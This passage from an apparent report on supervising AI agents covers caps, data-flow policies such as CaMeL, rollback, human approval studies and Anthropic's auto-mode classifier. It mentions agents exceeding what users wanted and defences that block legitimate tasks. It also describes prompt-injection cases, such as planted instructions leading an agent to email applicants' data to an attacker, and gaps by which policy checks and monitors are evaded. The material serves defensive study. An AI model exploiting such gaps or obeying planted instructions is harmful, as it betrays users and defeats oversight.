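A lower cap would reduce the loss, but it would also hold up correct refunds more often. With a limit of 40, the 37 correct refunds in September would all go through, but if bad weather delayed 60 parcels in December, 20 customers would have to wait for their refunds.

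The cap works better if the tool takes the whole list at once, like the `refund_orders` method described earlier. The tool could then reject all 82 refunds, and the employee would find out that something was wrong before the shop had paid any of them.

The counter has to sit outside the sandbox and cover the whole day, or two programs could pay 50 refunds each. If a program sent all 82 of its refunds at once, each call might read the count before any of the others had changed it, and all of them could pass. The developer can prevent this by having the tool reserve a place in the count before it pays.

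### Rules on where data may go

Checks on single calls can miss harm that takes two steps. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one, each permitted on its own. To stop this, software has to track where data came from.

Anthropic's placeholders for personal data can help enforce fixed limits. The host's MCP client swaps in the real phone number only when a placeholder arrives in a later tool call, so the client can also apply fixed rules about where that number may go. The shop could let phone numbers pass from the order system to the courier but not to a newsletter service. If a program sent a placeholder to the newsletter tool, the client would not look up the real number.

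Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere extended the idea in 2025 with CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

One model receives only this request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, gives it to a second model to extract the address, and sends the reminder. The second model has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions an attacker has hidden in the email, and the steps of the program stay the same.

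The attacker could still trick the second model into returning a different address. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore records which values each new value came from. It treats the address as untrusted because anyone could have written the email containing it. The interpreter checks a policy before every tool call. Here, the policy always lets the program fetch the email but lets it send the reminder only to a trusted recipient. The reminder goes out without a prompt if Bob's address is already on the user's list. Otherwise, the application can ask the user.

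CaMeL is a strict form of code mode. An attacker's text never reaches the model that chooses the actions, so the model's limited view, which hid the blank delivery dates in the refund example, is a protection here.

CaMeL's policies are less suited to caps. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with a logic for describing sequences of events, points out that CaMeL has no explicit language for rules about a whole run. A policy can check who receives a refund, but the shop would probably still need its own counter to enforce the limit of 50.

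### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated sets of applications and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In later tests, CaMeL stopped the attacks but also blocked much legitimate work.

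Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and compared it with an undefended agent:

| Model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

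Two other tests had similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks and found that turning on the policies reduced the number CaMeL completed by about half, to 18 of 48.

All three groups were presenting rival systems, so they had a reason to want CaMeL's drawbacks to look large. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, with nobody to approve the calls that a policy blocked. In real use, a person could have approved some of those calls so that the tasks could finish, but that would have meant more prompts.

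In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) instead describe CaMeL's performance drop on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest". One of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped to create CaMeL. Part of the disagreement may come from the policies. Garby and colleagues attribute the drop they measured to them, while Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with the policies off. Without the policies, CaMeL still stops an attacker from adding new actions but no longer checks where data goes.

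The rules in a policy also affect how many ordinary tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on the same enforcement software. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy that restricted the flow of information, and 62.5% under one with separate rules for individual actions and arguments.

Tests of Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' own system, show most clearly what is lost by relying on fixed rules alone. Kairos allows an action if its important values, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources and the recipient is permitted to see the data. It refers doubtful actions to a judge, which can be a person but was a second language model in the tests. With the judge, GPT-4.1 completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks and 2.7% of attacks succeeded. When Kairos refused every doubtful action instead, the attack success rate hardly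 changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. On this evidence, a developer who removes approval prompts still needs a judge for doubtful actions.

### Checking the program before it runs

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, does its main check before the agent's program starts. The agent writes in a restricted version of the programming language Scala. Sensitive documents arrive inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and the program can process their contents only with pure functions, which calculate a result and can't do anything else, such as write a file or contact a website. The result stays in the wrapper. If the program tries to use any other kind of function on them, the compiler, which translates the code so it can run, rejects the program.

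In an example from Odersky and colleagues, an agent compares confidential contracts and writes a summary to a file. Nobody has to read the agent's code to know that it can't send the contracts over the internet. The researchers report no significant loss in task performance, which looks much better than CaMeL's results, but they designed the system themselves.

The compiler checks what the program can reach, but it doesn't check whether the program is doing the right thing. Compiling the program won't reveal that it will issue 82 refunds, and the employee can't foresee that either.

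### Undoing calls afterwards

If a bad call gets past the limits, the shop may be able to reverse it. Cloudflare's rollback command works backwards through the log of completed calls, which matters when one call depends on another. If a program opened a customer account and then placed an order, rollback would cancel the order before closing the account.

The developer's code for undoing a method is called `revert`. For a method that creates a note, `revert` could delete the note. For `refund_order`, it would have to charge the customer again, which may need the customer's consent. A sent email can't be undone, so the developer can at best send a correction.

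Rollback skips any method that has no `revert` or whose connector is no longer available. If one reversal fails, the runtime tries the rest and reports the failures at the end. The runtime appears to label the run "rolled_back" if even one reversal succeeds, so an employee who saw only that label might wrongly assume that every change had been undone.

The command also applies to the whole run, so to recover the 45 mistaken refunds, the shop would have to take back all 82 and then pay the 37 correct ones again. Cloudflare describes rollback as compensation, not a database transaction, which would keep unfinished changes separate from other users' work. A customer may spend the money before the shop reverses the refund.

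Kairos tries to avoid this problem by delaying doubtful actions. It changes files in a copy that it can discard, and it holds some outgoing requests while the agent carries on with a stand-in reply. The stand-in works only if the agent doesn't need the real reply. In tests on open-ended tasks under attack, agents that carried on past one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, but those with two or more kept only 62%.

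### Permitted calls made for the wrong reason

Most of these limits would let the 82 refunds through. The program has a binding for the order system, the employee is allowed to pay refunds, and no refund is larger than its order. A data-flow policy would trace the order numbers and amounts to the shop's own records, which the developer would have every reason to trust. The refunds would exceed the cap of 50, but that cap covers only the number of refunds.

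The earlier suggestion to block refunds for orders without a delivery date would prevent the 45 mistakes only if the missing dates were left blank. A developer who knew enough to write that rule could also have told the model what they knew.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Garby and colleagues tested their own system on 1,296 attacked runs, and attacks succeeded in only two, both in the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent was following the user's instruction, so the software didn't block the payment. When the researchers removed the agent's option to treat the file as trusted, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the legitimate task either. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found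 a related gap in fixed plans, where an attacker can't add a new action but can steer the program into a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations. Small errors in the rules can matter. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that looked for a call's destination in fields with names such as `recipient` and `email`. AgentDojo's email tool used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, none of which was on the gate's list.

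The tracking software can have gaps too. Garby and colleagues show how a CaMeL program could reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. The program changes a variable only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, and the program can use it to decide whether to send an email.

Protection can also lapse when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data. The third received it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

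Even a correct rule can block legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of known payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list blocked payment to an attacker's account that resembled a real payee's, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. In this small test, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. One of the two models had resisted every attack without the list, so for that model the list blocked legitimate work without preventing any attacks. A bank could ask a person to approve first payments instead of refusing them, which would still require far fewer prompts than asking about every call.

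## Do people catch more errors call by call or by reading the program?

How much oversight the shop loses by switching to code mode depends on how well its employee supervised single calls. Approving a program instead removes a check if the employee read every refund prompt, but the shop loses little if the employee clicked "Approve" without reading. That employee might even read ten lines of code more carefully than 37 nearly identical prompts. Researchers have tested how well people judge single actions and how well they check code, but apparently never both on the same tasks.

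### What approval rates can show

Most of the published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked permission before most commands and file changes. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic warned that users who constantly click "approve" can develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking at what they approve. It added a sandbox where commands could run without a prompt, which cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic didn't report whether its employees read the remaining prompts more carefully.

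Anthropic has since published two rates at which users accept prompts, 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, although only the first user prevented any harm. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

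Users' settings suggest that they find permission prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

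Some approval prompts also give users little to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. A host application that asked the shop's employee to approve "run code" without showing the program would have the same problem.

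### Experiments with planted errors

To measure attention, researchers have to plant requests that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

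This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the results to support its own automated alternative to prompts. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

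People did much better in a shorter test. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They may have wanted some of the actions they allowed, since 30 of them let the agent call the airport and confirm a flight. They blocked about two thirds of the other six.

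Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. In a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time. The difference from the first group could easily be chance, but if approval fatigue were causing mistakes, fewer prompts should have helped. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

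A third group in Yan's study wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "never" or "ask", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action individually. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that people supervise better after writing their own rules.

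What a prompt contains also affects the result. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
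| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more of the facts. The last improvement, from the log to the summary, could be chance, because only 20 people used each display. Reviewers also took longer when they saw more. At 23.4 seconds each, approving the 37 correct refunds in the shop's example would take more than 14 minutes, and approving the faulty program's 82 refunds would take 32. An employee would probably speed up long before the end.

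### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely less on approving each action, but they also interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let about 20% of their sessions run entirely without prompts, a share that rose with experience. The study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users stopped Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

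Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

Watching works better with a slow agent than with a program. In the refund example, the program checks five orders a second and prints nothing until it finishes, so an employee lacks the time and information to object. People still miss things when they watch a slower agent click through websites. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) avoided manipulative web designs more often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. However, eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missing actions as a result.

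A developer can instead have the agent stop at a few points so that a person can check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at calculated intervals with one check at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.54% sooner with the intermediate checks, and 39 of them preferred them. These results measure time and preference, not how many errors people found. For code mode, they are some reason to split a long task into several short programs, so that a person can look at the results of one before the next begins.

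### How well people check an agent's code

Approving a program means finding faults in code that somebody else wrote. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect. The code passed the checks on the screen but failed in an unusual case or broke a less obvious requirement. The faulty refund condition is similar because it fails only when a delivery date is missing.

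Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but seeing a solution pass still seems to have reassured many of them.

Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The shop's employee may not read code at all, and would probably do worse than the beginners.

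Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more faults. Feedback may also have helped, because the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% after they saw how their first three solutions had done.

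Reviewers at work may not have ten minutes for a small piece of code. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42% of 317 respondents said they more often felt pressure to review faster since code authors had started using AI, while 13% said they felt it less often. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that agents produce far more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Both papers report opinions and don't measure missed errors, but Dissanayake's results would probably be worse under the conditions they describe.

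There is less evidence about how a program's length affects review. Each of Dissanayake's tasks involved a single function, so the results don't show how reviewers do on a program of several hundred lines. Hossain and colleagues included workflows of up to 12 steps. Reviewers who read the full log approved a third of the unsafe requests in the longest workflows, almost exactly their average for all lengths. But a log of 12 completed steps is easier to follow than a long program with loops and conditions.

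### The whole plan at once

Someone who reads the whole program can catch harm that separate prompts miss, because some harmful tasks consist of steps that each look harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the full invoice rows in a file called `report.csv` and then request permission to email it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this request gives the user no reason to refuse.

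If the model had written the task as a program, the three steps would be next to each other:

```typescript
const rows = await books.get_invoices({ quarter: "Q3" });
await files.write({ name: "report.csv", content: toCsv(rows) });
await mail.send({ to: auditor, attachment: "report.csv" });
```

A reader can see that the program never adds anything up and that the file contains every row. Both are true whatever the invoices contain, so the reader can catch the mistake before the program runs.

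Users seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or want a different approach, so the figure doesn't mean users find more errors in plans. A plan in plain language is also much easier to read than a program.

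Plans have a matching weakness because someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out. A program is more precise than a plan, since it gives the exact tools and conditions, but it still contains `order.total` where the employee would need to see 64.90 euros.

A sensible-looking procedure can even make people less critical. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could edit the plan and read each step.

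In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three summaries. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and whether the agent had met them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The researchers then built a new display around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

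The shop's employee could make the same mistake with the faulty refund program, whose procedure is reasonable apart from one comparison.

### Why the results don't settle the question

There appears to be no study in which some people approve calls one at a time while others read a program for the same task, with the same planted errors. The closest results come from experiments that differ in almost every respect:

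| Study | People checking | What they checked | Errors stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among many prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 18 actions, 7 of them not requested | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers who saw exact arguments | 12 requests, 6 of them malicious | 56.7% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | 6 functions, 2 with silent defects | 39.4% |

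People stopped the smallest share of harmful requests where those requests were rarest, which is also closest to everyday use. But Anthropic's testers also differed from Yan's and Hossain's participants in the work they did and how much they knew about the test. Dissanayake's participants had to repair a defect as well as notice it, which is harder than clicking "Deny". Because of these differences, comparing the 39.4% for reading code with the 13.6% or 59.6% for checking call by call doesn't show whether reading code works better or worse.

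The answer probably also depends on the kind of error. People can see a wrong rule, such as sending all the rows instead of the totals, in the program's text. If the program refunds an order that the employee remembers handing over at the counter, the employee can only recognise the mistake once the order number is filled in. A useful experiment would plant both kinds of error, make them rare, and record how long people took.

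### Aids to reading a program

Software can do part of the reading. The simplest aid is to check the program against precise definitions of the tools. Cloudflare's first interface allowed a tool to return anything, but suppose the shop's developer described a delivery record like this:

```typescript
interface Delivery {
  orderId: string;
  arrivedOn: string | null; // null if the customer collected the order
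}
```

With strict checking on, the TypeScript compiler rejects both versions of the refund condition, because each compares a date with a value that may be `null`. The model then has to specify how to handle orders without a delivery date, and the employee can read that decision in the program. The check depends on an accurate definition. If the delivery service records collected orders as "9999-12-31", the compiler accepts the value as ordinary text.

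Software can also list the program's call sites, so that someone who can't read code sees which tools the program uses:

| Tool | When the program calls it | Can change something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `list_orders` | Once, at the start | No |
| `get_delivery` | For every order | No |
| `refund_order` | For every order that meets the condition | Yes |

The employee would see immediately that the program pays refunds in a loop, but not how many it pays. The list can be incomplete if the program builds a tool's name as it runs, for example by joining "refund_" and "order". The host application can refuse programs that do this and tell the model to use the full names.

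A dry run supplies the missing numbers. The host runs the program with real orders and deliveries but replaces `refund_order` with a stand-in that records each request and pays nothing. With the faulty condition, the employee would see 82 refunds totalling 5,321.80 euros, instead of 37 totalling 2,401.30. Someone who knows the shop might notice, without reading any code, that this is too much. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such dry runs, along with previews of the agent's plan.

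The stand-in's replies may differ from the real tool's. For example, the trial run wouldn't show the order system's warning that it had already refunded a customer. Records may also change before the real run, so the host should pay only the refunds that the employee approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, also suggests previewing what an action will change, but leaves it to future research to test whether this improves people's decisions.

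If the shop pays these refunds every month, it can have a person review the program once and then save it for reuse, for example as a Cloudflare snippet. A programmer could spend an hour reading the code and testing it with missing dates before approving it, whereas an employee answering an on-screen prompt might spend 20 seconds. The shop would need a new review whenever the code or one of its tools changed. A mistake that the reviewer missed, or a new way of recording deliveries, could cause wrong refunds every month.

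### Review by a second model

A second model can check every request without fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and another model, the classifier, judges the rest before they run. It first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks a request, it reviews the request again with more careful reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

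Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then asks to run it, the classifier is supposed to examine the script.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the last set had only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

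In the later study, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

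The 13.6% comes from people who were mostly clicking through, and a careful reviewer may do better than the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

The classifier would probably miss the faulty refunds. It receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls so that an attacker can't use them to influence the classifier's decision. It would therefore receive an employee's request to refund late orders and a program that appears to do that, but not the 45 blank delivery dates. The employee who approves the program before it runs wouldn't see the blank dates either.
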